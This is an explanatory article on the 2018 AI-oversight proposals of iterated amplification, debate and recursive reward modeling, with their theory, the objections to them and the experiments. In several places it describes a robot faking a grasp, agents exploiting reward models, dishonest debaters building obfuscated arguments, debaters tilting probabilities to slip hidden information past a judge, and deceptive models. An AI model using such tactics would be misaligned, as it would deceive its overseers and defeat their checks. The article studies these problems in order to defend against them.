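# Iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling: the 2018 proposals for using AI to help align AI

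## The supervision problem and the three proposals of 2018

Iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling are three proposals for training AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot judge unaided. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published all three in 2018. In each, AI helps a human supervisor train an AI system. The purpose is alignment, meaning that the system acts as the people it works for intend. Hubinger (2020) still counted the three among the "major contenders" in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*.

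### Where a training signal comes from

A model learns from a training signal, meaning the labels, scores or rewards that measure how well it is doing. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) points out that most of machine learning takes this signal for granted. In practice, someone or something has to produce it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where the signal can come from.

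For some tasks, a program can provide an "algorithmic" training signal, for example by counting the score in a game of Go or checking whether a list of numbers is in order. Other tasks need a "human" signal, which a person gives by demonstrating the task (labeling an image, say, or steering a robot by remote control) or by judging the model's attempt. Tasks such as setting economic policy, designing a transit system or managing the security of a large computer network are "beyond human". No single person can do these tasks well or take in enough of the situation to judge whether an AI did them well.

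Waiting for results does not help much. Economic growth over several years would give some evidence of whether a policy was good, but a model that gets feedback only once every few years learns very slowly. So developers tend to use a proxy, something measurable that usually goes along with what they want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. A model optimized hard enough for satisfaction scores may keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. This part of the supervision problem worries alignment researchers most, because a wrong signal can produce a capable system that pursues the wrong thing, while a missing signal only leaves a task undone.

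### Reward models

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent, meaning a model that acts in some environment, tries things, receives numbers called rewards, and shifts toward whatever earned more. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. But nobody has a formula for "drives well", and no one can score an agent by hand for thousands of hours. The rewards can instead come from a second model, called a reward model, which learns from a limited number of human judgments to predict how people would score an outcome.

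The 2018 proposals build on a version from the year before, in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ran three processes side by side. The agent acts and learns from the rewards that the reward model predicts. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip. The reward model adjusts to fit all the choices collected so far. To do so it adds up its predicted rewards over each clip, which gives two totals, R1 and R2, and turns them into a predicted chance that the person prefers clip 1:

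exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

The predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is 50% when the totals are equal and about 88% when the first clip's total is 2 higher. Training adjusts the reward model so that its totals make the person's actual choices more likely. The person never has to assign a score, and gives feedback on less than 1% of what the agent does.

According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip this way from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of someone's time. Backflips suit the method because they are easy to recognize but hard to define. In the same account, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object. It only appeared to be grasping, but the people judging the clips approved. The researchers fixed this by adding thick lines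 to the picture to make depth easier to see. This was easy because the judges knew what grasping is and lacked only a good view. It is much harder to say what would similarly help people judge a transit plan.

### The order of events

Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, had been working on that harder case in blog posts for some time. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano (2016) asked how to turn a weak policy (a rule for choosing answers or actions) into a better one by using it many times. For example, suppose a question-answering system cannot determine whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. A person asks it how to measure solubility, then how much of each substance dissolves in a liter, and gets back 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar. The person concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble, and so uses several calls to the system to answer a question it could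 not answer directly. Another of Christiano's early schemes, ALBA, repeated a step like this, with each strengthened overseer training the next agent.

Ajeya Cotra, of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, summarized the approach in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (IDA), which gave it the name it often still carries. The summary was public by 5 March 2018, when habryka (2018) linked to it from the forum LessWrong in *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra*. In May, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models to argue against each other. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei published the amplification paper in October. In November, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), from DeepMind, added recursive reward modeling.

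The three proposals were not independent discoveries. Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote the debate and amplification papers. They also co-wrote the 2017 paper on human preferences with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind, who later co-wrote the paper on recursive reward modeling. The debate paper came out before the amplification paper but grew out of the same line of work. Irving and colleagues write that they "found debate while trying to better understand amplification". Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modeling as an instance of iterated amplification. Because much the same people had the idea the three papers share, their agreement is weak evidence that it is right.

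### Iterated amplification

Cotra's summary explains the loop by comparison with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that suggests moves. A slow search consults the network many times and finds better moves than the network would have picked alone, and the network is then trained to predict the search's choices. The search amplifies the network, and the training distills the search into a faster network. In iterated amplification, a person takes the place of the search. A large difference is that the rules of Go determine who won, whereas iterated amplification has no outside standard for a good answer, only the person's way of splitting up questions and combining the answers.

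In the notation of Christiano and colleagues, H is the human expert, X is the model, and Amplify^H(X) is H working with several copies of X. Four processes run in parallel:

1. H answers sample questions with help. H poses a subquestion, X answers it, H poses another, and after a fixed number of rounds H writes a final answer. A transcript records every decision H made.
2. A second model, H′, learns from the transcripts to predict those decisions: which subquestion H would ask next, and what H would conclude.
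3. H′ takes over H's role and works through many more questions with X, which yields a large stock of questions paired with answers.
4. X learns from these pairs, by ordinary supervised learning, to give the final answer in one step.

H′ is used to save human time. It has to learn only how to split questions and combine answers, which should take far less data than learning to solve whole tasks. It has to keep learning, because X keeps changing and so do the subanswers that H works with.

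At the start X answers at random, so it is no help to H. X first learns to copy the simple answers that H can give without help. H can then split slightly harder questions into parts that X can now answer, and X learns the answers to those harder questions too. The process repeats with progressively harder questions. The October paper trains a single X that improves continuously from its random start, while Cotra's version begins with a model that already imitates a human assistant at close to human level and proceeds in distinct generations. If all goes well, either method should produce a model whose answers approximate those of an enormous team of copies of H. The team itself exists only during training, and the finished model may reach its answers in a quite different way.

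Iterated amplification depends on the assumption that a person coordinating several copies of X does better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues argue that even if ten copies together are only 10% better than one, X can still learn from them.

Their example of a question too big for the person asking is what the largest risks are in implementing a hundred-page design document. To illustrate with invented details, suppose the document describes a new transit system. H does not read it through, but can look up small parts as needed. H asks one copy of X what could delay the tunnel, another what would happen if the tunnel flooded, and a third which costs the plan leaves open. X can answer the flooding question because in earlier rounds it learned from smaller ones, such as how many pumps the plan provides and what powers them, whose answers rest on single facts found on single pages. H then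 has to weigh a rare flood against a probable cost overrun. That is partly a value judgment, and the hope is that X learns H's values along with the engineering.

### Debate

Irving and colleagues ask less of the human. Their basic game has five rules:

1. Both agents see the question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements.
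4. A human judge reads the debate and decides which agent wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, so each agent tries to maximize its own chance of winning.

The judge's instruction might be as simple as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Both agents can be copies of one model that improves by playing against itself, as AlphaGo Zero did. To save time, a reward model can learn to predict the judge's verdicts and decide most of the training debates. After training, the debate is unnecessary because the user wants the answers given under the second rule.

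Debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, an agent that lies will tend to lose to an opponent that exposes the lie, and training should push both agents toward true and convincing statements. Irving and colleagues support the claim with an analogy to complexity theory, but say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

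"AI safety via debate" says that when a question is too large for the judge to read, the agents should reveal small parts of it in their statements. The paper does not discuss the transit plan, but a debate about it could go as follows. Two agents, Alice and Bob, both have all hundred pages. Alice answers that the largest risk is flooding in the tunnel, because every pump depends on one power line. Bob answers that the largest risk is the price of the trains, and shows the judge page 62, which provides for a backup generator. Alice shows page 88, which puts that generator at the lowest point of the tunnel. If Bob has no reply, then after reading two pages the judge can see that the flood risk is real.

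If Alice had answered page 62 by dropping the point about the pumps and naming a third risk, Bob should have won, because switching arguments counts as admitting defeat under these rules. This keeps debates short by limiting them to a single line of argument. The agents must also be unable to forge pages. The judge still has to decide whether a flooded tunnel is worse than overpriced trains, which no single page will settle.

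### Recursive reward modeling

The DeepMind proposal keeps the reward model of 2017 and tries to improve the judgments that go into it. Leike and colleagues state two assumptions. The first is that "we can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy." They reason that most people manage to learn what others want, and that machine learning has done well with other concepts nobody can define, such as how cats look different from dogs. The second is that for many tasks of interest, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the behavior that leads to it. They concede that this fails for some tasks, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking a bare "yes" may take as much work as finding it. They argue that asking for an explanation along with the answer makes evaluation the easier task again, since explanations are typically easier to check than to come up with.

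The user first trains an agent A1 by plain reward modeling on a task the user can judge alone. At each later step k, the previous agent A(k−1) helps the user judge the work of the new agent A(k). It can summarize large amounts of material, supply background, solve a subproblem the user has set, or interpret what goes on inside the new agent. With this help, the user gives feedback that trains a reward model, which is then used to train A(k). Leike and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so helper agents summarize the plot, trace the development of the characters and check the grammar. The helper's task always differs from that of the agent under evaluation, and the scheme can extend to harder tasks only if the helper's task is also simpler and narrower.

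In the transit plan example, which is not from this paper either, the new agent would write the risk assessment. The user cannot tell a good assessment from a merely plausible one without reading the hundred pages, so an earlier agent reports whether the cited pages support each stated risk, summarizes the chapters the assessment hardly mentions, and lists hazards that seem to be missing. The user trained this earlier agent on work small enough to check by hand, such as summaries of single chapters. The user then uses these reports to compare two rival assessments and pick the better one, much as the judges in 2017 picked between two clips.

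The second assumption seems to hold only partly in this case. Checking a risk that someone has pointed out is surely easier than finding it, but checking that an assessment has left nothing out may be about as hard as writing one. Leike and colleagues note that if the evaluation neglects some aspect of the outcome, the new agent may push that aspect in any direction. They suggest having one agent propose how to divide up the evaluation and another point out what the proposal omits.

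### What is left for the human to do

All three methods are forms of assisted supervision, in which AI helps people judge the work of an AI in training. The human remains the source of the training signal. Having AI do alignment research itself is a separate idea, and none of the methods requires it. The training techniques differ less than they appear to. The amplification experiments used supervised learning, while debate and recursive reward modeling use reinforcement learning. But Christiano and colleagues expect many important uses of amplification to involve learning a reward function too, and Irving and colleagues note that such features can be adjusted in either direction.

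The proposals differ more in what the human does. In amplification, the person divides the question and assembles the answer. In debate, the person listens to two sides and names a winner, and in recursive reward modeling, the person scores finished work using a helper's notes. The proposals also differ in who has to think of the generator at the bottom of the tunnel. In amplification, someone must ask a question that leads to it, and at first that is H. In recursive reward modeling, the helper has to flag it or the user has to think of asking. In debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to look for it, and the judge only has to understand it once the opponent raises it. Irving and colleagues count this as an advantage of debate, which can work even when no human could find the right subquestion. They add that amplification could gain the same advantage by training the questioner as an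 adversary.

In debate, however, the judge's information comes from partisan agents. A debater answering a question about the pumps is trying to win the argument about the whole plan, whereas in amplification, a copy of X that H asks about the pumps is rewarded only for answering that question well.

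## The theoretical arguments and the objections to them

One way to study how far a system trained by these methods could surpass its human supervisor is to use complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that has limited time, give the debaters unlimited computing power, and ask which questions a debate would settle correctly if both sides played perfectly.

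### What a limited judge can settle

A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. For a question 100 symbols long, a program that needs the cube of the length takes a million steps. A program that needs 2 to the power of the length takes about 10^30 steps, too many for any computer to finish. Theorists use polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible", and here it represents what the judge can work out.

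A judge answering alone can handle the problems in the class P, which a program can solve in polynomial time. If someone else supplies a solution and the judge only checks it, the judge can handle the larger class NP. Leike and colleagues give the example of a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Finding such a route may take exponentially long, but anyone can check a proposed one by following it. The question has the form "is there an x that the judge accepts?", so one helpful speaker can settle it by supplying x.

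Adding an opponent lets the judge decide harder questions. Alice makes a statement x, Bob replies with y, and the judge picks a winner. Against a perfect opponent, Alice wins only if there is an x such that for all y the judge sides with her. Chess problems have the same form, since White must find a move that leads to mate whatever Black replies. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. One such problem is playing perfectly in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

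The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomially many steps gives the right answer. The proof takes two lines because theorists already knew how to rewrite any PSPACE problem as a formula with alternating "there is" and "for all" quantifiers. In the debate, Alice chooses values for the variables under one kind of quantifier, and Bob chooses values for those under the other.

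### A debate about primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem by counting prime numbers. The six primes up to 16 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. If Alice claims there are seven, she has to split the range in half and give a count for each half, and the two counts must add up to seven. At least one count must then be false. Bob points to a false one, Alice splits that range in turn, and so on.

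| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 alone | 1 (15 is prime) | 0 |

After four halvings, Alice is committed to the claim that 15 is prime, which the judge can see is false because 15 is 3 times 5. The judge only had to add a few small numbers and test one number, without counting the primes. If Alice's total had been correct, she could have answered every challenge.

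For numbers up to 2^200 the debate needs only 200 halvings, so the judge has little work to do, but the debaters have far more. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite for an exact count up to 2^n takes about 2^(n/2) steps, which here is about 10^30. Bob also has to know which half is wrong. If he had challenged the range from 1 to 8, Alice would have won with a false total. If Alice keeps the error in one half each time and Bob can only guess, he has a 1 in 16 chance of reaching the false claim about 15, and practically no chance of finding the error in the large game. The verdict is therefore evidence about the whole question only to the extent that both players are good.

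### The same reach by recursion

Amplification also reaches PSPACE, which can also be defined as the class of problems that a recursion of polynomial depth can solve. For example, to count the primes up to 16, the human expert H asks copies of the model X for the counts from 1 to 8 and from 9 to 16, then adds the answers. X has learned to produce those counts from the counts for smaller ranges. After four halvings, each range is a single number, and the only question left is whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues therefore expect debate and amplification to have similar capabilities, at least in theory.

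Amplification and debate correspond less closely when good subquestions are hard to think of. Suppose someone wants the best of 1,000 vacation destinations and can compare two at a time. Amplification has to run something like a knockout tournament, about ten levels deep. In a debate, Alice names a destination and Bob names a better one if it exists, so two statements are enough. Bob does the searching that H would otherwise have to organize. Basic amplification therefore makes a stronger assumption than debate, namely that lying is harder than questioning a lie even when a human has to think of the questions.

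Leike and colleagues fit recursive reward modeling into the same pattern. Plain reward modeling resembles NP, since the agent proposes a behavior and the user checks it. When an earlier agent helps, the new agent proposes x, the helper responds with y, and the user judges x in the light of y. Each further level of helpers adds an alternation. They also cite the widespread belief that P and NP differ as support for their assumption that evaluating is easier than producing. This support is weak, because a difference between P and NP would imply only that some problems are easier to check than to solve, not that writing novels or assessing transit plans is among them.

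In 2020 Hubinger compared the proposals partly by these classes. He placed recursive reward modeling at NP and debate at NEXP, a far larger class of problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to check, provided that debaters may cross-examine earlier copies of each other. A later post, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, notes that recursive reward modeling had since been proved to reach PSPACE, and moves amplification up to EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time. (HCH, "Humans Consulting HCH", is Christiano's name for the endless tree of people consulting people that amplification tries to approximate.) All of these are lower bounds, so a better proof can raise a proposal's rank without any change to the training method. Hubinger also points out that no real model is arbitrarily strong, so the gap between NP and NEXP may matter very little in practice.

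### From perfect players to trained ones

Irving and colleagues call the complexity arguments "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They conclude only that, in theory, supervision need not be what limits the system. Even this may not hold for human judges, because the theorem suggests that only the debaters' ability matters once judging ability passes some threshold, and nobody knows whether people are above it. People suffer from belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. They may also need to weigh many pieces of weak evidence together, while a debate follows a single line of argument.

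In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that the theorem leaves out training, since a model may be unable to find a winning strategy even when one exists. They also doubt that an AI's advantage over people would be mainly computing power, because even a very intelligent machine is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of NP problems, let alone PSPACE ones. They think it more likely that the AI would have learned facts about the world that people have not.

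In Lechner and colleagues' model, the debaters do not know the judge's standards at the start and have to infer them from one verdict per question. For some problems, two opposed debaters can never learn the right answers, while two cooperating ones learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. The researchers also construct problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes if the judge is always right, but at least on the order of d times k if the judge errs k times. If d is 10, 20 wrong verdicts could lead to about 200 wrong answers. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct label after each round, mistakes grow roughly in step with the number of wrong labels. These are worst cases built for a proof, and natural questions may be easier, but they show that a model trained by a judge who is right 99% of the time will not necessarily be right as often.

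### When honesty takes too much computation

The prime debate shows another weakness of the original theorem. The honest player may need an exponential amount of computation, and a liar who needs less may win. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that avoid this for a narrower set of problems. Roughly, Alice writes out the whole chain of reasoning, Bob picks one step he says is wrong, and the judge examines that step. The honest side's work stays polynomial even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the reasoning gets, so a person checking a legal contract drafted by a language model would read a fixed number of sentences, whether the contract had ten pages or a thousand.

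Their protocols also close a gap left by Irving and colleagues. Checking a simulation by halving works only if the simulation involves no randomness. Otherwise Alice can choose the random events so that each step looks plausible but the final result is very improbable, such as a long series of coin flips that all land heads. In the 2023 version, Alice states the probability of the next event, and then each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. The fractional part of the sum decides what happens, so a liar who controls only one of the numbers cannot steer the outcome. The scheme works only if small errors in the probabilities have a limited effect on the end result.

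According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the main limitation is that the model must be able to lay out its reasoning in steps that people could check, given enough time and care. This excludes correct hunches that the model cannot explain. Reasoning of this kind covers much less than PSPACE, but still far more than anyone could check in practice.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits that a judge has to inspect. Suppose a computation has 2^20 logic gates, about a million. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's 20-bit address, its value and its two inputs, 23 bits in all. More generally, for any problem that efficient debate can decide, the number of bits the judge needs grows only with the logarithm of the length of the question. The result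 again assumes all-powerful debaters, and bits are an odd measure of human effort, because a judge may need an afternoon to understand a disputed step whose address takes a moment to read.

Bob may still face arguments in which he can tell that something is wrong but cannot easily find the error. This is known as the obfuscated arguments problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) deals with it by ruling out fragile arguments. Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers on the subject support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half actually do, so Alice has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob can pick one at random from her two thirds and has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false report. But if Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single false report would overturn her conclusion,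 and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the paper's rules, Bob wins such a debate by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors.

The work saved multiplies when each subclaim splits again. With 99 subclaims at each of three levels, there are nearly a million to search, whereas a 1 in 4 chance of success at each level gives Bob at least a 1 in 64 chance per debate. Repeating the debate raises that chance. Honesty is then the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, assuming nothing about how people reach their answers. The drawback is that many good arguments are fragile, such as a proof with 1,000 steps that fails if any one step does.

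### Whether alignment passes up the chain

In amplification and recursive reward modeling, each model helps to train the next, so people also need a reason to trust the final model. Leike and colleagues compare the argument for trusting it to a proof by induction. The user can align the first agent because they can judge its work unaided. If the user can always align the next agent with the help of an aligned one, then every later agent is aligned too, including those whose work no person could evaluate alone.

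Unlike a step in a proof by induction, a training step can introduce errors, and Leike and colleagues leave open whether these accumulate. If each step has a 99% chance of preserving alignment and the steps fail independently, the chance that none of 50 steps fails is 0.99^50, or about 60%. At 99.9% per step, it is about 95%. Smaller steps should make each successor easier to assess, but more of them are needed. The assumption of independence could make these estimates too low or too high. If later agents look for earlier mistakes and correct them, as Leike and colleagues hope, the chain may do better than estimated. But if all the agents share a blind spot, they would all miss the errors it hides.

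It is also unclear what the steps preserve. A spam filter that can only sort mail may never do anything its user minds, but that is little evidence of how a successor in charge of the whole mail server would act. Christiano responded with a stricter definition of alignment, under which an aligned agent must also judge a more capable agent in a way that preserves this same property. The induction works with that definition, but most of the difficulty then lies in building the first agent, which needs a disposition that nobody can test well until it has something powerful to judge.

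In March 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, objected to amplification on the grounds that a system built of aligned parts need not be aligned. He imagined good people who each carry out a tiny part of a huge computation by hand without understanding what it is for, so their goodness has no influence on the result. Amplification might be like this if each copy works for only a day. Such copies might learn some algebra by evening, but to design a system that uses advanced calculus they would have to follow rules they did not understand. Any understanding would belong to the copies as a whole, and that whole might not share their individual values.

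Christiano replied that the case for amplification had never been that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He thought misalignment comes from particular pressures in a system, which he called "problematic optimization", a search for results that people would not want. The plan was to start with weak agents that do no such searching, combine them in ways that add ability without adding the search, and repeat. Christiano granted that aligned agents could still end up running a misaligned search between them, and that amplification would then have gained nothing. Whether they must do so depends on whether difficult thinking breaks down into pieces that each make sense to whoever does them. Both sides had intuitions about this but no proof, and Christiano proposed testing it on simple tasks. That seems right, since the theorems above start from problems that already have a decomposition and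 so cannot settle the question.

### Correct answers with something extra

Yudkowsky's other main objection, which applies to nearly any method that trains on results, is that it is often easy to check that a piece of work does X but very hard to check that it does only X. For example, anyone can run a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and count the moves. But the same program might also switch the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends out cellphone signals, and no test of its cube-solving would reveal this.

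Yudkowsky saw one real attraction in amplification here. A model that imitated a person exactly would add nothing the person would not have added. But exact imitation may be harder than outdoing the person, much as it is harder to play Go indistinguishably from a particular master than to beat that master. An imitation that is merely good enough to fool an observer could contain anything the observer cannot detect. (Yudkowsky also argued that an AI able to imitate people this well would already be dangerous, which would leave a risky delay before the method became usable.)

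Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was not plausible and hoped to rely instead on informed oversight and on a search, before deployment, for situations in which the agent would behave badly. In informed oversight, a more capable overseer gets access to the inner workings of the agent it judges, for instance by sharing part of its network, and so can tell what an action was chosen to achieve. Christiano called both hard problems and said that proof that either was impossible would largely settle the matter against the approach. The objection therefore remains, in the form of two research problems that the 2018 procedures do not solve by themselves.

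*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that debate has its own form of the problem. Even when the judge reaches the right verdict and every statement is accurate within the tolerance of the rules, a debater can usually win in many ways and can choose among them to serve some other aim. In the transit example, a debater who is right about the flood risk might pick true facts that also make one contractor look bad. In the doubly-efficient protocol, which the paper analyzes, a debater can tilt its stated probabilities by amounts too small to lose the debate. Each tilt can convey a little information that was not asked for, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. As a partial remedy, the paper proposes that the opponent look for discrepancies that persist across rounds, which catches steady tilting but gives the judge more work.

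Hubinger's comparison of the proposals separates two requirements that these objections tend to mix. Outer alignment requires that people would like the result if a model pursued what the training rewards. Inner alignment requires that the model does pursue that, rather than some other goal that earned the same rewards in training. The complexity theorems bear at most on outer alignment. Even a training signal that always rewarded honesty could produce a model that gives honest answers because they are rewarded and that would act differently once it had the chance.

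Hubinger finds amplification the easiest of the three to reason about for outer alignment, because its ideal limit consists entirely of people, though they might still carry out a bad policy by accident or on purpose. The limit of recursive reward modeling also includes trained models, which could produce ideas that no person would. This makes the method more powerful but its behavior harder to predict. Debate's outer alignment depends on whether honesty wins, and Hubinger suspects that it sometimes would not, for example if more complicated positions are harder to defend whether or not they are true.

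None of the three basic procedures provides inner alignment, so Hubinger adds inspection of the model's internals to each. In amplification and recursive reward modeling, a person uses the model's help to look for deceptive or catastrophic tendencies. In debate, the debaters inspect each other and present what they find to the judge. A training signal for this inspection is hard to produce, because a debater needs examples of deceptive models to learn to catch deception, and the proposals are meant to avoid creating such models.

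## What the experiments tested and found

The 2018 papers contained few experiments. The debate and amplification papers each reported a small test on problems where a computer could check the answers, and the recursive reward modeling paper reprinted a result about plain reward models.

### Pixels, puzzles and Atari games

Debate is meant for agents more capable than their judge, but in 2018 there were hardly any such agents to test. Irving and colleagues therefore gave the debaters more information than the judge, rather than greater ability, by showing them a picture that the judge could not see. The pictures came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained beforehand to recognize a digit from a few randomly chosen bright pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

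In the debate, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels, then the judge decided which of the two digits was more likely, and the player arguing for that digit won. Neither player could misreport a pixel, but the liar could choose misleading ones. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images when the players revealed six pixels and on 85.2% when they revealed four.

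In these games the liar had to name its false digit before the first move. The researchers tried all nine possible lies for each image, and the liar won the image if any of them worked. In another version the liar did not have to commit to a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one. The honest player's share of wins then fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Suppose the picture shows a 4. A liar who has announced a 9 must convince the judge that it is a 9, so the honest player can concentrate on pixels that rule a 9 out. An uncommitted liar can switch to a 7 or a 1 if the honest player's last pixel makes that easier. Debate's rule against switching arguments serves the same purpose as making the liar commit to a digit.

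A search program with full access to the judge chose the pixels for both players, trying thousands of continuations before each move. The experiment therefore shows that the honest player can win when both sides play well, but not that training would produce such players. Some of the improvement may also not have depended on having an opponent, since an honest player choosing pixels alone would presumably help the judge more than random pixels do.

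Most of the lies that worked were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, for example that a 5 was an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because their rules let players reveal only bright pixels, so the honest player could not point to the dark gap where an 8 would have a stroke.

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five algorithmic puzzles. In one, a fixed rule shuffles 64 items, and the model has to work out where a given item ends up after many shuffles. The question of where it is after 20 shuffles can be split into two smaller ones, first where it is after 10, and then where an item starting from that position would be after 10 more. The model learned from answers put together in this way, without being given correct answers. It solved all five puzzles with at most a modest slowdown compared with a model trained on correct answers, though each training question took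 about twice as much computation.

Amplification required far fewer examples from the expert than ordinary supervised learning. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples per puzzle of how to split a question or combine the answers, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. But the expert was a hand-written program, and the researchers had picked puzzles with a known recipe for splitting. The shuffling recipe fits on one line but still required 7,000 examples, and Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need far more. Their result is evidence that the training loop can stay stable without an outside standard for the final answers, but they say it does not show whether people can split up real tasks.

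Leike and colleagues did not test the recursive step of their proposal, but they repeated a warning from earlier Atari experiments by Ibarz and others, who froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The predicted reward kept rising while the agent's actual game score collapsed, because the agent had found ways of playing that the reward model scored too highly. Leike and colleagues call such exploitation possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling, although they also list experiments in which agents trained on learned rewards did well. The danger extends to iterated amplification and debate, since both may use a learned model of the judge to save human time. A debater could then win with arguments that only the model of the judge would accept.

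### People in place of machines

Researchers can study whether people can judge a debate or split up a question by having people play the agents, since neither depends on machine learning. Irving and colleagues built a website where two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who cannot see it. Each debater may reveal one pixel in the whole debate. In their example, Alice truthfully says that one spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green above or below the spot, and the argument narrows until it depends on a single pixel that she can reveal. The researchers found it "extremely difficult to lie" once the players knew the game, but they played it only informally and reported no win rates.

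Ought (2020), a research organization, ran a more formal test of whether people can evaluate an argument when each of them sees only a small part of it. An expert read a movie review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and the subclaims with quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to rebut each step. Each judge saw only one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The claim passed only if all its steps passed.

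This method classified 55% of the claims correctly with no argument, 65% with quotations alone, and 69% with quotations and subclaims. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the cutoffs for passing a step afterwards, separately for each kind of argument. With other cutoffs, accuracy for the fullest arguments fell back to 55%. The judges also disagreed widely about the same steps, and it is unclear from the data whether adding subclaims helped.

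The mistakes are more informative than the averages. In one case, the claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. Both were plausible, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its political statement. The judges missed this gap, and the second expert could not point it out because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals, and no quotation could show that the claim did not follow from the subclaims. Similarly, the honest player in the MNIST game could not point out the dark pixels. Better rules might fix this, but it is less clear what would help with reviews whose opinion emerges only from two whole paragraphs, which no single judge got to read.

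In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tried full debates on harder material. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates about puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. One puzzle was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts. (It does not.) The debaters understood the physics, but the judges did not. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

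Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when very able judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could pretend not to understand a question, answer it with another question, or steer attention back to the stronger parts of the case. The team then made the debaters pick one disputed claim at a time and argue only about that. In response, the dishonest debater made vague statements early on and later gave them whichever meaning was convenient. To prevent this, the team added cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent as it was when it made the statement. The copy does not know where the debate went next, so it cannot tailor its answer. People cannot be copied, but teams of two can approximate this. Cross-examination seemed to help in practice as well as in theory, so the team moved on to arguments too large for either debater to check.

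### Arguments too large to check

By December 2020, the main result was the obfuscated arguments problem. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reported that a dishonest debater can often create this problem on purpose by making an argument whose fatal error neither side can find.

Their simplest example uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that the number has factors, but not what they are. Alice falsely claims that the number is prime. She picks a dividing point and says that there is no factor below it and no factor above it. Bob knows that one of these statements is false, but to tell which, he would have to find a factor, and that could take more computation than anyone has. If he guesses, Alice splits the range he picked in the same way. Nearly every small range she ends up defending contains no factor, so she nearly always wins.

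A judge might learn to distrust this particular trick. The physics debates worried Barnes and Christiano more, because they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied, and these looked much like honest arguments. An honest explanation of a physics puzzle can run to dozens of steps, and a mistake in any of them could make it wrong. A liar can respond as Bob does to Alice, by saying that there must be a mistake somewhere. The judge then sees a long argument that one debater trusts and the other does not, and whichever step the judge checks will probably look fine.

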